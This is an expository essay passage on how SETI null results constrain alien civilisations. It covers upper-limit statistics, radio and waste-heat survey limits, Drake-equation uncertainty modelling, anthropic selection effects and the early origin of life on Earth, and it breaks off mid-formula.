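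Someone who draws 300 marbles from an enormous bag and sees no red ones can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the marbles are red. If 1% were red, 300 draws would include three red marbles on average, and the chance of drawing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Similarly, a search that should have found three things on average has about a 5% chance of finding none.

### Ten years at Green Bank

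Since 2016, Margot's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has used the Green Bank Telescope to record signals between 1.15 and 1.73 GHz. The group aimed at 151 targets, but 70,857 known stars lay in the telescope's view, and the search would have detected a strong enough transmitter at any of them. The software flagged about 100 million narrowband signals, all from human technology. It discards signals that appear in more than one direction and signals that do not drift in frequency. A signal without drift probably comes from a transmitter that is not moving relative to the telescope. These filters removed 99.5% of the signals, and people checked the rest by eye.

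From this null result, Margot concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light-years (a fraction of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵) have an always-on transmitter that the search could detect. At that distance, the search could detect only transmitters with an EIRP above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,300 times Arecibo's. Solving the formula for n with η = 0.94 gives about 51,000, which suggests that roughly that many of the observed stars lay within 20,000 light-years.

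If the same limit held for all 100 billion stars of a galaxy like ours, there could be up to 6.3 million of these transmitters. If each transmitted towards Earth only 1% of the time, D would be 0.01 and the limit would be a hundred times weaker, at one star in 160, or 630 million transmitters.

Running the calculation forwards shows which hypotheses the silence counts against. For always-on transmitters of this power, with n = 51,000 and η = 0.94:

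| Stars with a transmitter | Number among 100 billion stars | Chance that the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 95% |

The search provides enough evidence to abandon the idea that one star in a thousand has a powerful beacon, but hardly any evidence against the Galaxy having 100,000 of them, because it would have found nothing 95% of the time even if there were that many.

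The efficiency of the software matters as much as the number of stars. Margot's group tested their software by inserting 10,000 artificial signals into the data, and it recovered 94% of them. Their imitation of a widely used pipeline, which averages the data over time, recovered 25.3% of signals drifting by 2 Hz per second and only 5.7% of those drifting by 8.88 Hz per second. At 5.7%, the upper limit from the same observations would be 16 times weaker. Thin gas between the stars also makes signals flicker. Outside the plane of the Galaxy, a signal that would be just detectable if it were steady would be detected only about 30% of the time, and it would need to be ten times stronger to be detected 90% of the time.

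### Counting the stars in the background

Each additional star in a telescope's view increases n and tightens the limit, so astronomers can strengthen an old null result by counting the stars in view more carefully. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) does this for a Breakthrough Listen survey that had targeted 1,327 stars. A previous team had raised the count to 288,315 using the catalogue of the European satellite Gaia, which misses many faint and distant stars. Mason and colleagues instead used a computer model of the Galaxy and estimated that 6,182,364 stars had been in view.

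About 301,000 of these were within 8,000 light-years. By the rule of three, at most about one star in 100,000 within that distance has an always-on transmitter with an EIRP above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. This limit is more than six times tighter than the UCLA limit, though it covers a smaller region. It also assumes that η is 1 and applies to signals with almost no drift. The UCLA test of a pipeline that averages its data suggests that the limit would be several times weaker for signals that drift quickly.

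In the model, the limit also depends strongly on the transmitter's power. The Green Bank observations would have detected a transmitter of 10¹⁸ watts at any of about 5.1 million stars, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of one star in 1.7 million. They would have detected a transmitter of 10¹⁴ watts, which is still stronger than Arecibo's, at only about 1,800 stars, which gives a limit of one in 600. The tightest limits are therefore on transmitters far more powerful than any that people have built.

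### An upper limit is not an estimate

The upper limit of one star in 100,000 is the value of f at which a search would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. The data fit f = 0 best, since a search is certain to find nothing when there is nothing to find. The data therefore count against reading the limit as "about one star in 100,000" and concluding that the Galaxy has about a million transmitters. The limit got tighter because Mason and colleagues counted more stars in old observations, not because anyone learned something new about transmitters.

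A low upper limit on the fraction of stars with transmitters does not prove that there are hardly any transmitters. The early Breakthrough Listen result implied that fewer than 0.1% to 0.01% of stars have a detectable one. In *Bayesian approach to SETI*, Grimaldi and Marcy (2018) extended this result to the whole Galaxy and calculated that it was consistent with no radio signals crossing Earth, or with as many as one to ten million.

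The 95% means that if f were at the limit, 95% of searches like this one would find something. It is not the probability that f is below the limit, which also depends on a prior. Someone who starts out thinking that every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely ends up with a credence of almost exactly 95% that f is below the limit. But someone who was already nearly sure that transmitters are rarer than one star in a billion had a credence far above 95% before the search began, and the null result adds almost nothing to it.

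### Wide signals and waste heat

A narrowband search would probably miss a civilisation that uses radio the way we now do. Mobile phone networks and modern radars spread their power over wide bands, and software designed to find signals a few hertz wide does not detect them. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for such emissions in images that the Very Large Array in New Mexico made between 2017 and 2026. The search covered ordinary hydrogen-burning stars within about 326 light-years, and the images record all the radio power between 2 and 4 GHz, whatever form the signal takes.

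The drawback is that stars emit radio waves too. Croft matched 51 radio sources to stars in the sample. Fifty of the stars were of kinds known to emit radio waves naturally, and the other source turned out not to be at its star. Because a flare can look like a transmitter, Croft counted detections of any strength as possible transmitters only at 32,985 stars that seem to be single, are not red dwarfs and are not in a class known to emit radio waves.

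Fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of those stars have a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. The rule of three would have given about 9 × 10⁻⁵, but this search had one steady detection, and Croft expected 1.3 by chance. A search with a single detection that might be real can still set a limit, but a weaker one, because the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7. This accounts for the difference.

The survey could not have detected a copy of Earth around any of its stars. It could have missed a steady transmitter of up to 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz at the median star in the sample. Earth's total leakage, at somewhat lower frequencies, is about 400 watts per hertz, a million times less. Even a civilisation with the energy supply of an entire planet would leak only about 4 × 10⁵ watts per hertz, by one estimate that Croft cites.

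Other searches look for heat, because a civilisation that captured much of its galaxy's starlight would have to get rid of the energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. The Ĝ survey ("G-hat") looked for this waste heat in 100,000 galaxies and, according to Wright and colleagues, found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight. By the rule of three, at most about three galaxies in 100,000 have such a civilisation, but a civilisation using half the starlight would have gone unnoticed.

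Wright and colleagues accept that this limit is weak, because it is close to the most that any civilisation could do, and they reject a claim that it "tremendously" narrows the possibilities. But they defend publishing it as a starting point for later limits. When physicists reported their first upper limit on neutrinos from the Sun, which was far above the number that theory predicted, a reviewer compared the experiment to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues answer that early humans probably did try this, and learned something from it.

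### Signals that nobody noticed

Astronomers may have found nothing because no signal has reached Earth since they began looking, or because they missed signals that arrived. Claudio Grimaldi, a physicist at the Swiss university EPFL, has worked out what would follow in each case.

*Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (Grimaldi, 2023) assumes that no artificial signal crossed Earth in 60 years. If signals begin somewhere in the Galaxy at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none starts to cross Earth in that time is about e^(−60r), which falls to 5% when r is 0.05, or five per century. This is the rule of three again, with 60 years in place of n stars. Grimaldi also gets a limit of five per century from an optimistic prior, and limits of three or one per century from more cautious priors.

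The median wait until the next signal reaches Earth also depends on the prior. Grimaldi's estimate is 60 years for the optimist, 170 for someone in between and 1,800 for the most cautious of the three. Detection could take much longer, since somebody would still have to be looking in the right way when the signal came. These estimates don't depend on how long signals last, which nobody knows, but they do assume that no signals came. The searches cannot establish that, because they would have missed most kinds of signal.

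We may have been missing signals for 65 years. If so, more may be passing now, and better telescopes might soon detect one. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, asks how many signals we would need to have missed for there to be a 95% chance that at least one signal is detectable today.

The answer depends mainly on s, the share of the Galaxy's transmitters that are within range of our telescopes. For signals that last much longer than 65 years, Grimaldi's formula reduces to

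number missed = ln 20 / ln(1 + s)

which is close to 3/s when s is small. If telescopes could detect the signals from anywhere in the Galaxy, s would be 1 and five missed signals would be enough. If they could detect them only within 100 light-years, s would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and we would have to have missed about 8.6 million. Shorter signals make the number larger still. If they last a year on average, we would have to have missed 66 times as many at short range.

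Grimaldi compares these numbers with the roughly 3,500 potentially habitable planets within 100 light-years and calls the shorter-range scenarios unrealistic. EPFL's *If alien signals reached Earth, why haven't we seen them?* (2026) more cautiously calls them highly unlikely but not strictly impossible. The caution is right, because missed signals could have come from anywhere in the Galaxy, which has about 10 billion such planets. But 8.6 million missed signals would still mean that about one in 1,200 of those planets had a transmitter whose signal reached Earth, and that nobody had recognised any of them.

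The idea that we have probably missed alien signals is a weaker reason for optimism than it sounds. Grimaldi concludes that if signals have reached us unnoticed, we have the best chance of detecting one from several thousand light-years away, and even then only a few would be detectable in the entire Galaxy.

### Planets that show no life

The same reasoning applies to simple life, but the observations have yet to be made. Angerhausen and colleagues calculate that astronomers would have to examine about 40 planets and find no sign of life on any of them to conclude that the fraction of planets with life is below 0.2, and about 80 to conclude that it is below 0.1.

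These numbers are for 99.9% confidence, much stricter than the 95% used in the radio searches. With perfect observations, the upper-limit formula gives 31 and 66 planets at 99.9%, but only 14 and 29 at 95%. Angerhausen and colleagues require a few more planets than the formula gives because they want the limits to hold even for someone who starts out optimistic.

They tried five priors for the fraction of planets that are inhabited. One treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, two are roughly neutral, and one is extremely pessimistic. The most optimistic is based on the Solar System, counting Earth as inhabited and Venus and Mars as lifeless. Each prior has two parameters, α and β, and the best estimate of the inhabited fraction is α / (α + β). Each lifeless planet observed adds 1 to β. The Solar System prior starts at α = 2 and β = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.4. After 80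 lifeless planets, the estimate falls to 2/85, or about 0.024.

Angerhausen and colleagues arrived at their figure of 20 to 50 planets because the choice of prior matters little after that many. This is true of the upper limits, and of the best estimates if we compare them in percentage points. But the pessimistic prior starts with α and β both at 0.005, so after the same 80 planets its best estimate is about 0.00006, or one inhabited planet in 16,000. The optimistic prior gives one in 42. Both priors put the fraction below 0.1, but their estimates of the number of inhabited planets still differ by a factor of almost 400.

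Planned telescopes may not reach 80 planets. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed space mission, might examine about 6 Earth-like planets in its basic form and 16 in a larger one. Using one of the neutral priors, Angerhausen and colleagues calculate that finding no life on 6 planets would put the inhabited fraction below 57%, and finding none on 16 would put it below 28%, both with 99.9% confidence. NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might examine about 20, and finding no life there would put the limit at 23%.

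Imperfect observations reduce what a search can show, and some imperfections do more damage than others. If each planet has a 50% chance of being a small gas planet that does not belong in a sample of rocky ones, astronomers can make up for it by observing twice as many. Observing more planets does not make up for the chance of overlooking life on each one. Suppose that astronomers examine 50 planets, find no life, and are 80% sure of each negative result. In the worst case, 10 of the 50 are inhabited after all. With 500 planets, the number would be 100, so the best estimate of the inhabited fraction could never fall below 0.2. By this reckoning, a 5% chance of overlooking life on each planet does more harm than a 50% chance that a planet does not belong in the sample.

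Even a perfect survey of our neighbourhood would reveal little about the number of inhabited planets in the Galaxy. In *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) imagined that astronomers had examined every habitable planet within 100 light-years and found no sign of life. Their prior for the average number of planets with detectable life in the Galaxy ranged from 0.00001 to 100 million, with equal probability for each of the 13 orders of magnitude. Finding nothing ruled out roughly the top two orders of magnitude and barely changed the probabilities of the rest.

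Finding life on just one of those planets would have a much larger effect. The same observer would then be more than 95% confident that over 100,000 planets in the Galaxy have detectable life. Balbi and Grimaldi add that this conclusion would be weaker if life can travel between planetary systems, because life on the neighbouring planet and life on Earth might then share a single origin.

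## How probable aliens were before anyone looked

Even if 100,000 stars in the Galaxy had powerful radio beacons, the largest searches would most likely have found nothing. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence against aliens, and weak evidence leaves the posterior close to the prior. So how probable we should think aliens are now depends mostly on how probable they were before the searches began.

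People usually estimate that probability with the Drake equation, multiplying their best guesses for each factor to get a number of civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong even if every guess is sensible.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Their toy example has nine factors, whose product is the probability that a given star has a civilisation. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is

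(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Anyone who trusted this number and then looked out at an empty galaxy would be right to call it a paradox.

But suppose that 0.1 is only the middle of a range, and that each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew the nine factors at random and got an empty galaxy 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. No factor can be more than twice its best guess, but each has a 10% chance of being less than a fifth of it, and a single factor that low shrinks the whole product. About four draws in five give fewer than 100 civilisations, and the median is about 9. A few draws in which most of the factors are high give thousands, which pulls the average up to 100.

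Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler version. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but finding none shouldn't surprise anyone, because the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails. It is a mistake to treat the expected number as a prediction. Someone who multiplies best guesses is claiming to know every factor exactly, usually without meaning to.

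### The full model

Sandberg and colleagues then replaced each factor in the real Drake equation with a range. Most of their ranges are log-uniform, meaning every order of magnitude in the range is equally likely. For example, a log-uniform factor between 0.01 and 1 is as likely to be below 0.1 as above it.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
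| ne, habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction of those on which life appears | from a rate of life formation with a spread of 50 orders of magnitude |
| fi, fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The fourth row does most of the work. If life starts at a rate of λ per unit of volume per year, and a planet offers a volume V of suitable material for t years, the chance that life starts there at least once is

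fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

The time could be anywhere from ten million to ten billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, since life might need an ocean or only pockets of brine in floating ice. The rate λ is far more uncertain than either, because the first living thing may have needed a long chain of molecules in the right order, and the odds of getting such a chain by chance fall exponentially with its length. There are about 10³⁰ possible RNA sequences 50 units long and about 10¹²⁰ that are 200 units long, so not knowing whether life needs a short chain or a long one makes the odds uncertain by 90 orders of magnitude. The right chemistry might also make such a chain much more likely to form than it would be by chance, but nobody knows whether it does.

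The first life might also have been bad at evolving. Sandberg and colleagues point out that life on Earth, with a genetic system that evolves well, took more than a fifth of the age of the universe to produce intelligence. Life with a system that evolved ten times more slowly would not have done so yet.

They summarise all this with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude, for the number of times life would start on a habitable planet. They set the median at one, which they meant to be generous, and the standard deviation at 50 orders of magnitude. This gives about a 50% chance that life starts on most habitable planets, a slightly smaller chance that it starts on hardly any, and very little chance of anything in between.

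The resulting mean for N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The mean is so much higher because very large values can raise it enormously, while very small ones can hardly lower it. A galaxy in which N is a billion adds as much to the mean as a thousand in which it is a million, but it makes almost no difference whether N is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁸⁰. Much of the 27 million comes from the possibility that civilisations last for billions of years. L, the time they last, has a median of a million years but a mean of about 540 million.

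Because N is an average, it can be below 1. If civilisations appear at random times, the chance that the Galaxy has none at a given moment is about e^(−N), which is 73% when N is 0.32.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate a 52% chance that N is below 1, which they use to approximate the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. They also calculate a 38% chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one civilisation for every ten billion galaxies, which they count as being alone in the observable universe. They conclude that our seeing no aliens should not have surprised anyone, but not that there are none. The same model gives a 48% chance that N is 1 or more.

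### What the silence adds

These probabilities do not yet take into account the fact that nobody has found anything. Sandberg and colleagues update them on four different versions of that fact, one at a time:

| Evidence | Median N | Chance that N < 1 | Chance that N < 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 59 light-years | 0.0048 | 57% | 42% |
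| No galaxy-spanning civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 8.1 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

The four results differ because each kind of silence rules out a different range of N. By the rule of three, finding nobody at 1,000 stars is evidence that no more than about three stars in 1,000 have a detectable civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues use a galaxy of 300 billion stars, so that limit is about 900 million civilisations. Numbers higher than that already had very little probability in the model, so removing them changes almost nothing.

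The second kind of evidence requires the probability that there is no civilisation within a distance d. Let n be the average number of civilisations per cubic light-year. A sphere of radius d has a volume of 4πd³/3, so it contains 4πnd³/3 civilisations on average. Divide the sphere into m tiny cells, each equally likely to contain one. The chance that every cell is empty is

(1 − 4πnd³/3m)^m

and as the cells get smaller this approaches

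e^(−4πnd³/3)

Sandberg and colleagues print the formula for this case as 1 minus this expression, which is the chance of at least one civilisation within d. That would make silence more likely the more civilisations there were. This looks like a slip in the text and not in the calculation, because the median of N falls in their results, as it should.

Sandberg and colleagues cite 59 light-years as the distance at which somebody could detect radiation like ours. A sphere with that radius has a volume of about 850,000 cubic light-years. If there were on average one civilisation per million cubic light-years, the chance of having none in that sphere would be 43%. If there were ten times as many, it would be 0.02%. It is generous to assume that people would have noticed any civilisation that near, since Croft's survey could not have detected a copy of Earth around any of its stars.

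The evidence about galaxy-spanning civilisations comes from the Ĝ survey's search for waste heat. Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50% chance that it is possible for a civilisation to take over its whole galaxy, and a 1% chance that any given civilisation would manage it. The first assumption limits the strength of this evidence, because if taking over a galaxy is impossible, the survey is certain to find no such civilisation, however many smaller ones there are. The probability of finding none is therefore at least 50%, and the likelihood ratio in favour of an empty galaxy is at most 2 to 1. Doubling the odds raises the probability of an empty galaxy from 52% to about 68%, close to the 66% in the table. The median falls by 14 orders of magnitude only because the probability is spread so thinly over low values of N that a modest shift moves the median a long way.

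Settlement, the basis of Hart's argument, is different because a single civilisation could fill the Galaxy and stay there. Most estimates put the time needed at around ten million years. The absence of settlers is therefore evidence about every civilisation that has ever existed in the Galaxy, not only the few that are near us and transmitting now. If N is 1 and civilisations last a million years on average, about 10,000 must have appeared over the past ten billion years. Even if 99% of them stayed at home, 100 would have set out, and it would be very surprising if all of them had failed. So the absence of settlers is strong evidence against N being 1, and even against much smaller values.

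The 99.6% therefore depends on the assumption that some civilisations would spread and that we would know if they had. Sandberg and colleagues allow that we might not know, which brings the figure back towards 52%. Searches of nearby stars for signals have added only a few percentage points.

The silence is evidence against a large N, and it lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor most, because that factor had the most room to be small. In the settlement case, the median of fl falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median of L hardly changes. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is a reason to think that life rarely starts, and only a very weak reason to expect civilisations like ours to be short-lived. That conclusion would no longer hold if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

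### Whether the assumptions decide the answer

Sandberg and colleagues chose the spread of 50 orders of magnitude. With a spread that wide and a median of one origin per planet, nearly half of the probability must fall on cases where life almost never starts, so a result close to 50% is unsurprising. A critic could say that the result only restates the uncertainty they assumed.

They first reply that the result holds when the assumptions change. With every other factor set to the most optimistic published estimate, there is still a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰. They also raised the rate at which life starts by a factor of 10 billion, to about once a year on each habitable planet, and report that this has only a minor effect. A rough calculation gives about a 45% chance that N is below 1 in that case, compared with 52% without the change.

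The second reply replaces their own judgement with published estimates of each Drake factor. They picked one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them to get N, and repeated this many times. The mean of N was 53 million and the median was 100, but N was below 1 in 30% of the draws and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 10%. Among published values of N, 64% are above 100. Mixing factors from different authors breaks up any one author's tendency to be optimistic, or pessimistic, about all of them.

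Sandberg and colleagues answer the charge of "garbage in, garbage out" by saying that they are measuring the range of informed opinion, not the truth. They think the published estimates are too narrow and lean towards optimism, because sceptics write fewer papers about aliens. If even these estimates leave a good chance that the galaxy is empty, they argue, a fairer set would make that chance higher.

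These replies support the claim about the Galaxy much better than the stronger claim about the observable universe. If the spread in the rate of life formation were 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, a rough calculation gives about a 30% chance that N is below 1, which is still enough to remove the paradox. But the chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ would drop from 38% to less than 1%. The published estimates also give weaker support to the claim about the universe, because only five of those for fl are very low, between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁵, and the rest are between 0.001 and 1. When Sandberg and colleagues tested how much their results depended on which estimates were in the collection, their 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy could have been anything from 27% to 52%, while their 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe could have been anything from 0.2% to 20%.

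How likely it is that we are alone in the observable universe therefore depends on whether we can justify taking extremely small probabilities seriously. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) notes that humanity is almost certainly not alone if at least one in 10²⁴ planets in habitable zones produces a technological species. But Sandberg and colleagues' distribution gives almost a one-in-three chance that even simple life starts on a smaller fraction of habitable planets than that. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a reason, from chemistry or biology, to think that the rate cannot be so low.

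### Why life on Earth tells us so little

The most natural reason to think aliens are probable is that life started here. If the one habitable planet we have examined thoroughly is inhabited, life cannot be all that improbable.

But nobody picked Earth at random. Anyone who wonders how common life is must live on a planet where it started, just as someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that they all won, however unlikely they were to win. The statistician Brendon Brewer wrote in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that if only one planet had intelligent life, we would find ourselves on it. This is called a selection effect, because the way we made the observation guaranteed its result.

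Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate how much our existence shows about the number of observers in the universe. They imagine an observer, Alice, who knows only her own memories. If the universe has M observers, the chance that one of them has exactly Alice's memories is εM, where ε is tiny. Given that she exists, the chance that a randomly chosen observer is Alice is 1/M. The product of the two is ε for any M of at least 1. So Alice learns that the universe has at least one observer, but nothing about how many more it has. If there are a million suitable planets, her existence is evidence against the chance of observers on each planet being much below one in a million, but it does not favour a chance of one in ten over one in a thousand.

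Without the random choice, Alice's existence would be more likely the more observers there were. Brewer and colleagues calculate that she could then be 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life in a prison cell. They see this as a reason to reject the rule that leads to it. But some philosophers accept such a rule, and for them our existence is strong evidence that observers are common.

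Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects the selection argument on different grounds. Whitmire says that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, just as we judge whether a coin is fair by how probable a run of heads was before the flips. If abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, is easy, that probability is close to 1. If it is hard, meaning that it typically takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the probability is below 0.1. Life on Earth therefore favours easy abiogenesis by a likelihood ratio of more than 10 to 1. Whitmire compares this to a couple who have an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If the two cases are equally common, someone who knows only that they were conceived should be 99% sure that their parents used no contraception.

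That reasoning is correct for parents but does not carry over to planets. Some couples use contraception and others don't, and most children come from those who don't. "Life starts easily" and "life starts rarely" are competing claims about all planets. If there are enough planets, somebody exists to ask the question under either claim, and everybody who asks it lives on an inhabited planet. Whitmire's ratio would be right if we had chosen Earth before knowing whether it had life.

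### What the early start of life adds

Life began early in Earth's history. The planet had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and the oldest undisputed microfossils are about 3.5 billion years old. If life usually took many billions of years to appear, such an early start would be very unlikely.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, show how the selection effect weakens this argument too. Creatures who could study the origins of life evolved nearly four billion years after life began. If evolution always takes about that long, then a planet of Earth's age could have such creatures only if life started early.

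Their model has life starting at a constant but unknown rate. If the rate is high, an early start is practically certain. If it is very low, life started once, by luck, and was equally likely to do so at any moment that would have left enough time for us. The likelihood ratio between a high rate and a low one is therefore roughly

time within which life had to start / time within which it did start

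On optimistic assumptions, life started within 0.2 billion years and could have started at any point in the first 3 billion, so its early start favours a high rate by 15 to 1. If life took up to 0.8 billion years and had to start within 0.9 billion for us to exist, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and the early start is almost no evidence for a high rate.

Even at 15 to 1, the posterior still depends on the prior. Spiegel and Turner considered rates from 0.001 to 1,000 origins per billion years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. That prior gives a 50% chance that the rate is below one per billion years, and the optimistic evidence cuts this to about 12%. But they could equally have started the range at 10⁻²², a rate at which life would arise about once in the observable universe. By a rough calculation, the posterior chance of a rate below one per billion years would then be about 40%.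 When they used a prior that treated all rates as equally likely, a high rate was almost certain with or without the evidence. They found that Lineweaver and Davis, in an influential earlier study, were confident that life is common because they had implicitly used a prior of this kind.

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, avoids choosing a prior for the rate by comparing just two hypotheses, that life starts quickly or that it starts slowly, relative to the time for which Earth is habitable. Kipping also treats the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, and looks for the lowest likelihood ratio that any value of it would give. That occurs when intelligence usually takes far longer than Earth has. For a sufficiently early start, the ratio is at least

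T / 2t

where T is the length of time for which Earth can support complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time that had passed when life left its first trace. The 2 comes from the selection effect. If life and intelligence are both slow and both have to fit into the time T, life is about twice as likely to fall in any short period at the beginning as it would be if it could come at any time.

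The microfossils favour a quick start to life by at least 2.8 to 1, and disputed traces of carbon in crystals 4.1 billion years old favour it by 8.7 to 1. In 2024, geneticists and geologists estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago, only 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) calculates that this date raises the ratio to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. The ratio stays at 10 to 1 or above even if Earth's habitable future is longer or shorter than expected, or if an earlier civilisation arose on Earth more than 500 million years ago and left no trace.

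Kipping cautions that the new date may not survive scrutiny, and that a quick start under Earth-like conditions would not make life common if such conditions are rare. Another caveat is that the formula treats the evolution of intelligence as one slow step. Sandberg and colleagues note that more slow steps would strengthen the selection effect, because life would have had to start even earlier to leave time for them all. With four slow steps after the origin of life instead of one, the same reasoning gives a ratio of between 5 and 6 to 1.

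Brewer and colleagues agree that the early start favours higher rates without ruling out very low ones. They also explain that statisticians have published different formulas for the same evidence because some treat the date of our own arrival as already known and others treat it as further evidence. Both approaches are legitimate as long as nobody counts the same fact twice.

Sandberg and colleagues left life's early start on Earth out of their model because of the selection effect. If the early start favours "life starts easily" over "life starts rarely" by 13 to 1, including it lowers the model's 52% chance that N is below 1 to about 16%, by a rough calculation. Counting only the microfossils lowers the 52% to about 32%. The early start is probably the best evidence-based argument against their numbers.

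The early start of life on Earth does not bring the paradox back, though. It may be a reason to expect more microbes, but it is not evidence of how often intelligence follows. The model assumes that intelligence develops on at least one living planet in a thousand, and Sandberg and colleagues think this factor may be as uncertain as the origin of life. Intelligence appeared after most of Earth's habitable time had passed, and Kipping's first analysis slightly favours intelligence being rare, by 3 to 2.

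A second origin of life would be much better evidence than the early date of the first. We could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, but, as Spiegel and Turner point out, our existence did not require life on a neighbouring planet too. The selection effect would therefore not apply to life on Mars that began separately from ours, or to a second, unrelated form of life on Earth.

### What astrobiologists think

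Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues (2025), in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked astrobiologists in 2024 whether they agreed that extraterrestrial life, of at least a basic kind, is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Of the 521 who replied, 86.6% agreed, fewer than 2% disagreed and the rest were neutral. In separate surveys, 67.4% agreed that organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria are likely to exist. For organisms at least as intelligent as humans, 58.2% agreed and 10.2% disagreed.

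People who doubt that life exists elsewhere might be less likely to become astrobiologists, so Vickers and colleagues put the first statement to scientists in other fields, and 88.4% of them agreed. Physicists and biologists did not differ significantly either, although people often suppose that physicists are impressed by the number of stars and biologists by the number of things that had to go right for life to arise.

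The 86.6% is the share of respondents who think that life elsewhere is likely, not the probability that it exists. By "likely", each of them might mean anything from 55% to near-certainty. The statements also cover the whole universe, which makes them weak claims. Somebody who accepted Sandberg and colleagues' model, with its 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, would think there is a 62% chance that we are not, and could agree that intelligent aliens are likely.

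Vickers and colleagues think the result justifies moderate but not high confidence, because the agreement rests on so little evidence. One reviewer of their paper thought even moderate confidence was too much, since the evidence was effectively zero. Vickers and colleagues replied that indirect evidence counts too, and an informal panel of four at the UK Centre for Astrobiology scored the evidence at seven out of ten. Much of that indirect evidence must be the number of habitable planets and the early start of life on Earth. But the number of habitable planets doesn't show how often life starts, and the selection effect weakens the evidence from life's early start.

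Astrobiologists do not seem credulous about particular discoveries. According to IBTimes UK's *Did NASA Find Alien Life?*, a later survey of hundreds of them, taken after the 2025 announcements about K2-18 b and the Martian rock, found that most did not think scientists had probably found life in either place.

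## Explanations on which silence is what we should expect

Some people suggest that searches have found nothing because aliens hide or use signals nobody on Earth would recognise. Silence cannot refute these explanations, because it is what we should expect if they are true. But it doesn't favour them over the view that there are no aliens, since silence is just as likely in that case.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that there are no aliens near Earth, 0.06 that there are aliens who don't hide, and 0.04 that there are aliens who hide perfectly. Decades pass and nobody finds good evidence of any. If the chance of that is 0.01 with aliens who don't hide and 1 in the other two cases, the credences become 0.957, 0.0006 and 0.043. Hidden aliens have become slightly more probable, but only because visible ones have become much less probable. The odds of no aliens against hidden aliens are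 22.5 to 1 both before and after the silence.

Meanwhile the credence in near aliens of any kind has fallen from 0.1 to 0.043. Someone who concludes from the silence that the aliens must be hiding, and keeps the credence at 0.1, is making Earl Warren's mistake about the saboteurs.

### When every search fails for the same reason

Hiding is harder to defend as an explanation for a whole galaxy than for one group of visitors, because a single exception could end the silence. If 10,000 civilisations each independently had a 99.99% chance of staying out of sight, the chance that all of them did would be only 37%.

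The calculation changes if all civilisations stay out of sight for one shared reason. Perhaps travel between the stars is impossible, or everyone communicates in a way that our telescopes do not record. The chance of complete silence is then at least the chance that this reason holds, however many civilisations there are.

Sandberg and colleagues make the same distinction about searches. An individual failure spoils one search and leaves the others alone. If each search has a probability p_indiv of failing in this way, and a working search would miss the aliens with probability m, then the chance that K searches all find nothing is

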